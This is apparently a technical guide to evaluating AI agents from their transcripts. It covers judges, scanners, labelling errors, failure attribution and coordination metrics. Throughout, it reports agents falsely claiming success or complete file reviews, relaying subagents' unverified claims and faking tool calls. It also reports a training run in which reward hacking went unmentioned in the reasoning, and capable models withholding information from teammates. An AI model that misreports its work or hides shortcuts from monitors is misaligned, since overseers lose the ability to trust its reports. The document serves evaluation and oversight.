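Someone who relies on the status field needs to know how often "success" is wrong. The two remaining scaffolds recorded "success" for 2,014 runs, of which 1,425 (71%) had failed. They recorded "fail" for 454 runs, all of which had failed. An evaluator can find both problems by tabulating the status against the grade for a few hundred runs before using the field.

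These rates may not apply to current agents, since all four AppWorld models date from 2024 or earlier. The τ²-bench models are newer, but the labels there depend on how the agent words its report. The program counts "has been" alone as a claim of completion, so if an agent in Mia Li's case cancelled the ticket, truthfully wrote "your reservation has been cancelled" and never booked the new flight, the program would record a false success. Any grading errors also carry over to the labels, so if a faulty reference solution causes a correct run to be graded as a failure, the program would record the agent's accurate report as a false success.

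### Why confident wording misleads AI judges

An evaluator without a reliable grader might use an AI judge to catch false successes. Advani tested five models as judges on about 300 of the τ²-bench transcripts. Each judge classified the task as completed or not completed and gave its confidence in that verdict. Advani converted each answer into a failure score, so "completed" with 90% confidence became 0.1 and "not completed" with 90% confidence became 0.9.

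The metric was *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

The best result from any judge under any instructions was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. GPT-4o, reading the full transcripts, got 0.488, slightly worse than guessing. Giving the judges the task's full specification, including the expected actions, did not help much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.632 with it.

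To find out why, Advani compared the judges' scores for false successes and honest failures. The judges gave the honest failure the higher failure score in 70% to 82% of pairs, even though both runs in each pair had failed. On a scale from 0 to 1, failure scores were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs with confident wording than for runs with wording that admitted failure. The judges were treating the agent's claim of success as evidence that it had succeeded.

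Advani also reports that judges scored no higher than 0.54 on AppWorld, but that result is much less informative because the test set had 100 false successes, 100 honest failures and no genuine successes. A perfect judge would have answered "not completed" all 200 times with equal confidence and scored 0.5.

### Simple text classifiers

A much simpler method worked better on τ²-bench. Advani trained *text classifiers* on labelled examples to learn which words and two-word phrases are more common in false successes than in genuine ones. The classifiers give rarer phrases more weight and add up the evidence for each transcript. On tasks absent from the training data, the simplest classifier reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.83 for a neural network with 184 million parameters.

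Advani argues that the classifiers catch four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. If each method flags the most suspicious 10% of transcripts, a classifier catches 72% of false successes and the judge catches 13%. These percentages come from samples with very different proportions of false successes, as a short calculation shows:

share of false successes in the sample = share flagged × precision / recall

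*Precision* is the share of flagged runs that are false successes, and *recall* is the share of all false successes that the method flags. Each method flagged 10% of runs. The classifier had 50% precision and 72% recall, so about 7% of the runs in its sample were false successes (0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72). The judge had 58% precision and 13% recall, so the share in its sample was about 45% (0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13). Even a perfect judge that flagged only 10% of the runs in that sample could catch at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so it is the fairer comparison, and it still favours the classifier, at 0.85 against 0.64.

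The classifier flags transcripts that resemble earlier false successes. It can't check a database either, and at the 10% setting half of its alarms are false. When Advani trained classifiers on airline transcripts and tested them on shop transcripts, or the reverse, AUROC fell to 0.70 or below. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's AUROC to 0.83.

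Some of the classifier's success may also come from the way Advani made the labels, since both rely on the agent's wording. Removing the 30 most useful phrases lowered AUROC by only 0.001. But in that test the same tasks appeared in the training and test data, so the classifier could have recognised tasks that agents often fail.

These results support using a classifier to choose which runs people should read first. They don't rule out better judges, because none of the five models was from 2026 and each had to answer one broad question about a whole transcript. The section on labelling errors covers how to validate a judge for a particular job.

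### Claims to have read every file

For their benchmark, OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues used a program to establish what the agent had done and an AI judge only to interpret what the agent had written about it. The benchmark has five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a short brief. The collections range from 100 source files of a billing service to 519 documents from a software team's backlog. The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm whose response is switched off.

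The study tested twelve models with 20 runs per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs in total. Every collection of files fits within the context window of each of the eight proprietary models, so a lack of space would not explain any files those agents skipped.

The program counts a file as *touched* if a tool result the agent could see contains at least one line that appears in no other file in the collection. A search that returns one such line is enough, but listing the file's name is not. This rule is lenient, since in 17.8% of the runs where the agent touched every file, it read less than half of the lines.

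Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. For those 774 runs, the judge (Claude Opus 4.8) received the agent's final report and a list of the files the agent had and hadn't touched. The judge then classified each report as disclosing the gap, omitting it or claiming a complete review.

| What happened | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
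| Incomplete, gap admitted | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, complete review claimed | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The last two rows make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, and Smyth and colleagues call them misleading. In the most extreme example they print, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 mathematical proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

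Omissions can be harder to spot than false claims because every statement in the report may be true. In one run, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service. It had done so, but it had never opened 85 of the files, and compiling a file does not show the agent its contents.

Counting omissions can change which model looks more honest. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5. But Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in another 66%, which Claude Opus 5 never did. With both faults counted, Claude Opus 5 has the lowest rate of all twelve models, at 59%, and Grok-4.6 has 76%.

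Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Unread lines almost certainly caused the difference, not the false claim itself, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more, partly because many of those runs were on the proof task, where defects were hard to find. But users who see such an admission know to check the rest, which a false claim gives them a reason to skip.

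When the researchers repeated each of the judge's decisions eight times, 91.1% of the runs got the same verdict every time, and most disagreements were between omission and overclaiming. This consistency doesn't prove that the verdicts were right, but the judge had an easier job than Advani's because it didn't have to work out which files the agent had opened.

The rates apply to a narrow kind of work. They come from only five tasks, which Smyth and colleagues designed to require thorough reading, mostly by trying them on Claude Opus. Simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour.

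### Merging subagent records

All of these figures depend on the subagents' records. Claude Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of its 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5 in 44. The agents' software stores subagent activity in different ways. Smyth and colleagues had to collect each subagent's session and add its file-reading calls and their results to the main transcript before they could measure anything.

In one run, Claude Fable 5 divided the 221 payment files among six subagents and reported that it had covered all of them. The combined logs of the main agent and subagents confirmed this, and the agent found all four defects. If only the main agent had been logged, the files read by the subagents would have been missing from the record, and an honest report could have looked exaggerated.

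Merging also helps locate an error. Suppose a subagent opens 30 files but reports reading 40, and the main agent tells the user that the team read 40. The main agent has passed on what it received, but the user still gets a false report. In documentation quoted by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

To find out whether subagents improve reporting, the researchers did another 1,200 runs with six models, requiring subagents in half and prohibiting them in the other half. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

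Both percentages depend on how many reviews were incomplete. With subagents, misleading reports fell from about 46% to 31% of all runs, but when a review was incomplete, the report was less likely to disclose it.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought (CoT), before they act. This reasoning can be useful evidence of why an agent did something, though it may not be an accurate record. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) compared ways of catching *reward hacking*, which means cheating to get a higher score. In coding tasks, a monitor that read the agent's reasoning did much better than one that saw only its actions and outputs.

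A model produces its reasoning in the same way as its final message, so the reasoning is also a self-report. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the highest rate of false success on τ²-bench, often used its reasoning to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Training can also change what a model writes without improving its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

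According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. An evaluator who counted only the terms would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1).

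In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the idea that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

An evaluator can still search the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts and read the runs that contain them. A run with no mention needs its actions checked as carefully as any other. Comparing two models by how often they mention shortcuts is especially risky, because their developers may have trained them differently.

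### Checking claims against the record

Self-reports are most useful when an agent admits failure or incomplete work. On AppWorld, every "fail" reported by the two selected scaffolds was correct. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of 240 proofs line by line and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap, so the user knew where to look next. An admission that affects a score still needs checking, since an agent could wrongly report a failure.

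Self-reports should also be scored separately, because users act on them. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated homes, where each run had to end with a report such as "success" or "off". They measured how often the home ended in the correct state and, separately, how often both the state and the report were correct. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each reached the correct state in about 40% of runs, but the state and report were both correct in 37.1% and 17.4% of runs, respectively. InternVL3.5-38B often completed the task but kept going until it ran out of steps without reporting anything. A single pass rate would not have shown both that the models completed the task about equally often and that they differed in reporting.

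For every other metric, the evaluator should treat a self-report as a list of claims and check each one against evidence suited to that claim.

| Claim | What to check |
|---|---|
| "I cancelled the reservation." | The reservation's status in the final database |
| "I looked up your membership tier." | A tool result with the customer's profile, earlier in the transcript |
| "I read all 240 files." | Text from every file in the tool results, including those of subagents |
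| "All the tests pass." | The test output after the last change to the code |
| "The subagent confirmed it." | The subagent's own tool calls and results |
| "I am 90% sure." | The pass rate across many runs with the same stated confidence |

An agent's stated confidence can only be checked over many runs. If an agent says it is 90% sure it succeeded in each of 50 runs, about 45 should pass. If only 28 do, its stated confidence is far too high, and averaging it would overestimate the pass rate.

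Some claims, such as "I considered several alternatives", describe activity that leaves no trace. An evaluator should mark these claims as unsupported rather than false, and leave them out of the count of completed work.

The check fails if the agent wrote the evidence. A file called `test_results.txt` is still a self-report if the agent typed its contents, even when a tool later displays them, so provenance tags are useful here too. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The tool record therefore has to come from the harness or the tool server, and the evaluator should query the environment directly to check any claim about a final result.

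## Labelling errors in transcripts with AI judges

Evaluators check an agent's claims against the record one run at a time. To measure how often agents refuse, break a rule or misuse a tool, they have to label thousands of transcripts consistently and count the labels. Any automatic method for labelling transcripts is called a *scanner*. It can be a few lines of code that match text, or an AI judge with written instructions.

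### Errors that code can match

Code is a better choice than an AI judge when an error always leaves the same trace. A failed tool call usually returns a status or a standard message, such as "command not found" or "permission denied", and a program can list every such message with the command that caused it. The program should search only the tool results, because if it also searches the agent's messages, it will count the same error twice when the agent writes "I got a permission denied error".

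*Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) describes how simple counts exposed the most serious fault in 6,390 cybersecurity transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI staff first read some failed runs from ten tasks and noticed refusals, then plotted the length of every transcript. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, labelled B4, were around 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of the agent's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it typically entered through the tool for submitting answers. B4 called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its pass rate therefore did not measure its skill in almost a third of its runs.

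Matching text works less well when agents can express the same behaviour in many ways. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched runs on the security benchmark Cybench for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few refusals, but reading the transcripts turned up clear refusals that contained none of these words. Reading is also needed to find soft refusals, such as those of the AISI agents that declared the task impossible or summarised their progress and then stopped calling tools.

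### Writing a rubric

An AI judge uses a *rubric*, a written procedure for deciding whether a behaviour is present. Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for this kind of analysis, and Dubois and colleagues propose seven steps. The two lists overlap enough to combine into one procedure.

1. State the question and decide what the answer is for.
2. Collect the transcripts and check that they contain everything the judge needs to answer the question.
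3. Read examples, including passes, failures, runs that hit a limit and successes that were suspiciously short.
4. Narrow the question to specific signals, and write conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for the label.
5. Try the rubric on a small batch, read the judge's explanations and revise the wording.
6. Have people label a *held-out* sample, meaning transcripts that nobody used to write the rubric, and compare their labels with the judge's.
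7. Compare how often the label appears in passed and failed runs.

The purpose set in step 1 determines which mistakes the evaluator can tolerate. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Such events are rare and easy to confirm, so the evaluator can accept false alarms and check every flag by hand. However, the judge must miss as few cases as possible. To estimate how common a behaviour is, the evaluator has to measure both false alarms and misses.

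The rubric that Kirgis and colleagues used to find agents that gave in to pushy customers on TAU-bench Airline shows what step 4 produces. The judge flags a run only if all three of these conditions hold:

- The airline's policy clearly forbids what the customer wants.
- The customer presses for it, for example by asking for an exception or repeating the request after a refusal.
- The agent then takes, or commits to, the forbidden action in order to satisfy the customer.

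If Mia Li insists on changing her basic economy ticket and the agent eventually changes it, the run gets a flag. If the agent changes the ticket at her first request, it still breaks the policy, but not under pressure, so the run gets no flag. A judge asked only "did the customer persuade the agent to break the rules?" could label the second run either way.

Dubois and colleagues grade refusals with four labels, ranging from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. In early trials, the judge sometimes continued the security exercise instead of grading it, so they clarified its role in the instructions. They also recommend that the judge write its explanation before its label and cite the relevant message, because judges sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript.

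The evaluator must also choose how much text the judge reads at once. AISI's staff had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read one message at a time, after finding this more reliable than having it read whole transcripts. Dubois and colleagues used whole transcripts because an agent can refuse at first and comply later, which no single message would show.

A low error rate on single messages can cause large errors when an evaluator counts the runs that contain a flagged message. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of messages, independently of each other, a harmless transcript with 300 messages has a 95% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99^300). AISI avoided this by reporting the share of messages with each label. On ten tasks that no model solved, 20% to 60% of the messages from three models told the user that the task was impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions. These figures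 are less certain than the counts for B4 because staff only spot-checked the judge's labels.

### Docent and Inspect Scout

Evaluators do much of this labelling with two tools. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, lets an evaluator upload transcripts, describe a behaviour in ordinary language and refine the description into a rubric. A language model then applies the rubric to every transcript. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent to look for six kinds of behaviour in HAL's logs, including violated instructions, failed tool use and attempts to verify an answer.

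UK AISI and Meridian Labs developed Inspect Scout, which builds on the Inspect framework. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, it can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel. It includes ready-made scanners for refusals, calls to unavailable tools and signs that a model knows it is being tested. Users can also write their own scanners using text patterns or an AI judge. Scout can compare a scanner's results with human labels supplied in a file.

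Both tools make it cheap to produce many labels, but neither ensures that they are correct, so the check in step 6 becomes more important. For long transcripts, AISI paid about £30 to check 90 runs for one behaviour, or roughly 33p each.

### Checking the labels by hand

Precision is the share of a judge's flags that are right, recall (or *sensitivity*) is the share of real cases it flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A judge can do well on one of these and badly on another, as Kirgis and colleagues found when they compared two judges with their own review of the airline tasks.

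| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks flagged | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Sound tasks flagged | 12 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Precision | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Recall | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Specificity | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Both judges found nearly every faulty task, but GPT-5 also flagged almost half of the sound ones. An evaluator who trusted GPT-5's labels would have counted 35 of the 50 tasks as faulty instead of 25. The recall figures may also be too high, because the researchers started their review from the judges' labels and could more easily have missed a fault that neither judge had flagged.

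Agreement between AI judges is no substitute for human labels, because models can make the same mistake for the same reason. The two judges agreed in flagging 29 tasks, but GPT-5 was right about only 23 of all the tasks it flagged, so at least 6 of the 29 were flagged wrongly.

For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues measured precision but not recall. They read samples of the runs that GPT-5 had flagged through Docent.

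| Benchmark | Label | Flags checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | Broke an instruction | 49 | 0.87 |
| CORE-Bench | Verified its results | 31 | 1.00 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Broke an instruction | 36 | 0.94 |

These results are good, but the samples are small. Even with 31 correct flags out of 31, the true precision could be as low as about 91%. GPT-5 also judged some runs from agents built on GPT-5, and Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes favour their own outputs. Claude Sonnet 4 largely agreed with GPT-5 on the AssistantBench label, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

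Kapoor and colleagues left out recall because confirming a flag is much easier than searching long transcripts for faults the judge missed. Without recall, the flags give only a minimum for the number of runs with a fault. If a judge with a precision of 0.87 flags 200 runs, about 174 of them have the fault, but the number of unflagged runs that also have it is unknown.

Dubois and colleagues report the best agreement with human labels. On 400 hand-labelled samples, their judge detected refusals with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.998, and it chose the correct label out of four 99% of the time. But refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a single researcher supplied the human labels. The check also led the team to widen the definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that give up and call the task unsolvable. They then tested the revised judge on the same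 validation set, which was no longer held out, so a fair test would need new samples.

### Correcting a count for the judge's mistakes

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct its count. Suppose a judge looks for agents that change a booking without the customer's consent, and flags 8% of transcripts. Hand-labelled samples show a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. If the true share of such transcripts is p, the flags come from two groups:

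flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04. The behaviour occurs in 4% of transcripts, half as often as the judge's count suggests. With 1,000 transcripts, the numbers are as follows.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
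|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 912 | 920 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Only 32 of the judge's 80 flags are correct, a precision of 40%. The judge wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless transcripts, but these are 24 times as common as transcripts that contain the behaviour, so they produce 48 false flags. With the same error rates, precision would be even lower for a rarer behaviour.

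| True share | Share the same judge flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | none |
| 1% | 5.8% | 14% |
| 4% | 8.0% | 40% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 80% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 94% |

With this judge, evaluators will overcount any behaviour that occurs in less than 20% of transcripts and undercount any that occurs in more. They will also understate differences between agents. If one agent shows the behaviour in 1% of runs and another in 4%, the judge flags 5.8% and 8%, so a fourfold difference appears to be a 1.4-fold difference.

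For the same reason, a precision measured on one benchmark does not carry over to another. GPT-5's precision of 0.66 on the airline tasks was measured on a set in which half the tasks were faulty. If only 10% of a benchmark's tasks were faulty, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 52% of the tasks, and fewer than one in five of those flags would be correct.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. If the specificity of 0.95 came from 100 harmless transcripts with 5 false flags, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.98. The corrected share would then range from zero to nearly 8%. The formula also requires the judge's error rates to be the same for every agent. They may differ between agents with different writing styles, because confident wording can mislead judges.

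Kirgis and colleagues advise checking a balanced sample, with equal numbers from each class, but this can give a misleading estimate of recall. Suppose the evaluator reads 50 flagged and 50 unflagged transcripts from the 1,000 above. The flagged half will contain about 20 real cases, and the unflagged half will probably contain none, because only 8 of the 920 unflagged transcripts are real cases. Recall then appears to be 100% instead of 80%. The evaluator has to scale the count of real cases in each half up to the size of its group, and read several hundred unflagged transcripts to find a few missed cases.

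When a behaviour is rare and serious, reading every flagged transcript is often simpler. With 80 flags, this would confirm 32 cases, or 3.2% of runs. That figure is a minimum and doesn't depend on an estimate of specificity.

### Comparing labels with outcomes

An accurate count of errors does not show that the errors caused failures. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing how common each label is in failed and successful runs before trying anything more elaborate. Kapoor and colleagues' figures for HAL show why this comparison is needed.

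| Benchmark | Label | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Broke an instruction | 67% | 45% |
| CORE-Bench | Broke an instruction | 63% | 28% |
| SciCode | Failed tool use | 98% | 100% |
| AssistantBench | Blocked by the environment | 56% | 2% |

On SciCode, 98% of failed runs had a tool error, but successful runs, meaning those that passed at least one part of a task, had them just as often. A developer who saw only the figure for failed runs might spend weeks working on the tools.

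Much of the gap in the last row comes from the rubric, so the row is weaker evidence than it appears that crashes and blocked websites cause failures. The judge could apply that row's label only if the agent had given no final answer, and a run without an answer is very unlikely to succeed. A similar problem affects the finding that CORE-Bench agents succeeded in 29% of runs in which they corrected an error and 10% of the others. The rubric counts a correction only if the agent eventually finds the file it was looking for, so it selects runs that had already overcome an obstacle.

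Differences between tasks and models can also produce such gaps, since weak agents may both break more instructions and solve fewer tasks. Kirgis and colleagues recommend statistical models that adjust for these differences, and advise against causal claims without an experiment. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether fixing a labelled error would have made the run succeed or only revealed another error. Finding out would require restarting the run from that point with the error corrected.

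### Blaming one agent and one step

Developers of multi-agent systems often want to know what caused a run to fail. They can use MAST, a list of ways in which teams of agents fail, to name what went wrong, but to fix the system they also need to know which agent and which step were responsible. Identifying these is called *failure attribution*.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. In this benchmark, an error is *decisive* if replacing that one action with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest is the right answer. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

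Language models did poorly in the original study. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On runs from a hand-designed system, the best accuracy for the step was below 9%. Naming the agent is easier because one agent may act many times in a run, so a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

The low score was partly due to the prompt, which left the model to count the messages and guess the labellers' rules. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on the hand-designed system with GPT-4o, which was also given the correct answer to each task. Numbering the steps in the log and adding a short reminder of the human labellers' guidance raised accuracy in identifying the step with the error from 6% to 24%.

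Later results are better, though still low for the exact step.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in the original study | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| FALAT, automatically generated systems | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| FALAT, hand-designed systems | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| TraceElephant, complete logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

*FALAT* (2026) presents a method that traces the dependencies between steps back from the failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) present TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures whose logs include each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. Removing the inputs and the description of the system cut accuracy in identifying the step responsible for the failure almost by half. Who&When provides only the outputs, and the researchers estimate that in at least 21% of its cases,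 these are not enough to attribute the failure reliably.

The two benchmarks also define blame differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent fails to catch it. Who&When attributes the failure to the first agent, because its error came first and correcting it would have made the run succeed. TraceElephant attributes it to the checker, because the run could still recover until the checker failed. A judge that names the same agent on both benchmarks must be wrong on one of them.

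### When experts disagree

Accuracy against a single label may be the wrong measure if careful people can choose different steps. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans in one run, each with its own mistake. In others, two agents both contributed to the failure. For example, a lead agent told a browsing agent to click a button that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

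*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct attribution. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently marked every step that they thought had contributed to the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and only one expert marked 56.1%. The experts disagreed partly because they had different strategies in mind. For example, an expert who expects the agents to search the web first will see starting with code as an error, while another will accept it.

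MP-Bench therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them and compares this ranking with a model's. A score of 1 means a perfect match. On the hand-designed system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and a random ranking scored 0.13. On the shorter runs from automatically generated systems, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that models did poorly on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks assumed one right answer, not because the models lacked ability.

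The evidence supports only part of that conclusion. In Ma and colleagues' review, GPT-5 found the labelled step in 7% of the uncertain cases and 53% of the clear ones, so ambiguous labels explain many apparent mistakes, but it missed almost half of the clear cases. Some of the experts' disagreement may also come from oversights, since they worked alone on long logs and, unlike the Who&When labellers, did not discuss their answers. A ranking that scores well above random also doesn't show that a developer could rely on its top suggestion.

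Some newer tests allow for ambiguity but still define correct answers. *DeFA* (2026) reports results on one of them, Who&When Pro, where some runs have several acceptable answers.

Ma and colleagues go further and test whether the blamed step caused the failure. Their system edits the suspected instruction or plan, keeps everything before it and runs the agents again from that point. This turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. It confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the suspected causes, depending on the tasks, and left the rest undecided. Users of this method should also rerun the same step without the edit, because some failed runs would pass on a second attempt anyway.

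### Does a judge only move the problem?

Critics object that if nobody can trust a score without reading the logs, and a language model reads the logs, then somebody has to evaluate that model, perhaps with another model. AI judges also cost money that could pay for more runs or more tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that checking a transcript for one specific behaviour is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that fails as an agent can still be a competent judge. They point out that judging also takes less computation, because a judge processes a transcript only a few times, whereas an agent reprocesses its growing context at every step. The regress ends once people label a sample, because the judge's error rates are then measured against human labels rather than another model's.

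The case for using AI judges is convincing for narrow questions on which people agree. For example, a judge matched the human labels almost perfectly on whether an agent refused. The case is weaker for questions that require several judgements at once. To decide whether a benchmark task was faulty, GPT-5 had to compare the policy, the customer's instructions and the answer key, and it wrongly flagged 12 of 25 sound tasks. Such a judge can still save work by choosing which tasks people should review, but the number it flags is not a usable estimate of how many are faulty.

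Human labels are less reliable for identifying which agent or step caused a team's failure, because experts often disagree. Before any discussion, TraceElephant's labellers had an agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer can use a judge's suggestion as a starting point and test it by rerunning the step. But a table that ranks agents by how many failures a judge blamed on them would mostly reflect the judge's rules for assigning blame.

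## Measuring coordination between agents

A developer who knows which agent caused a failure still may not know whether the agents worked well together, or whether one agent could have done the job alone. Suppose two agents share the work of changing Mia Li's flight. A policy agent reads the airline's rules and a booking agent uses the tools. The policy agent writes that the airline cancels basic economy tickets within 24 hours of booking, and the booking agent then cancels JK9O19.

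Suppose one agent sends a booking agent a message stating a rule, and the booking agent then cancels a booking. The log contains the cancellation and the message, with its sender, recipient, length and time, and a program can count all of these. An evaluator can only infer that the message led to the cancellation, because the booking agent may already have known the rule. The evaluator could test this inference by running the task several times with and without the message.

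*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) distinguishes *communication*, the passing of messages, from *coordination*, the strategic direction of the agents' activities. Logs record communication directly, and analysts infer coordination from it.

A coordination rate near zero is also hard to interpret. According to *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), it can mean that agents declined to read the shared memory, that there was nothing in it to read, or that it was still empty when they looked. For Google's Gemini models, there was nothing to read. An analyst therefore needs to know what the memory contained whenever an agent could have read it.

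Even a complete log may not explain why agents share little information. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, models were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. A poor result could mean that a model was unable to cooperate well or that it chose not to. To distinguish between the two, the researchers automated one side of the communication. They found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

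### Five measures of a team

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, covering 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. In an *independent* team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a *decentralised* team, all the agents debate each other. In a *centralised* team, a lead agent directs the others and checks their work. A *hybrid* team has a lead agent and some direct contact between the others.

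| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns per run | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Message density | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Efficiency | 0.466 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.120 | 0.074 |
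| Error amplification (from transcripts) | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

*Overhead* compares the number of turns, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response:

overhead = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%

A centralised team averaged 27.7 turns per trial and a single agent averaged 7.2, so the team's overhead is (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2, or 285%. The paper also describes overhead as the number of messages between agents and, elsewhere, as a multiple of the token budget. Neither description fits the figures. Independent agents send each other no messages but have an overhead of 58%, and every system had the same total of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. The centralised team spread those tokens over 3.8 times as many turns, which left about 170 per turn instead of 670. The 285% therefore doesn't estimate extra cost, which also depends on how much context the scaffold resends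 at every turn.

The evaluator's settings, such as step limits, can also change the overhead. In this study, a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a decentralised team could take up to 27 (three agents, each taking up to three steps in each of three debate rounds).

*Message density* is the number of messages between agents divided by the number of turns. The decentralised, centralised and hybrid teams each sent about 11 messages per run (density multiplied by turns), so the hybrid team's density is lower only because it took more turns. An agent can also raise the density by splitting one long message in two.

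*Redundancy* measures how similar the agents' outputs are:

redundancy = mean of cos(e_i, e_j) over all pairs of agents

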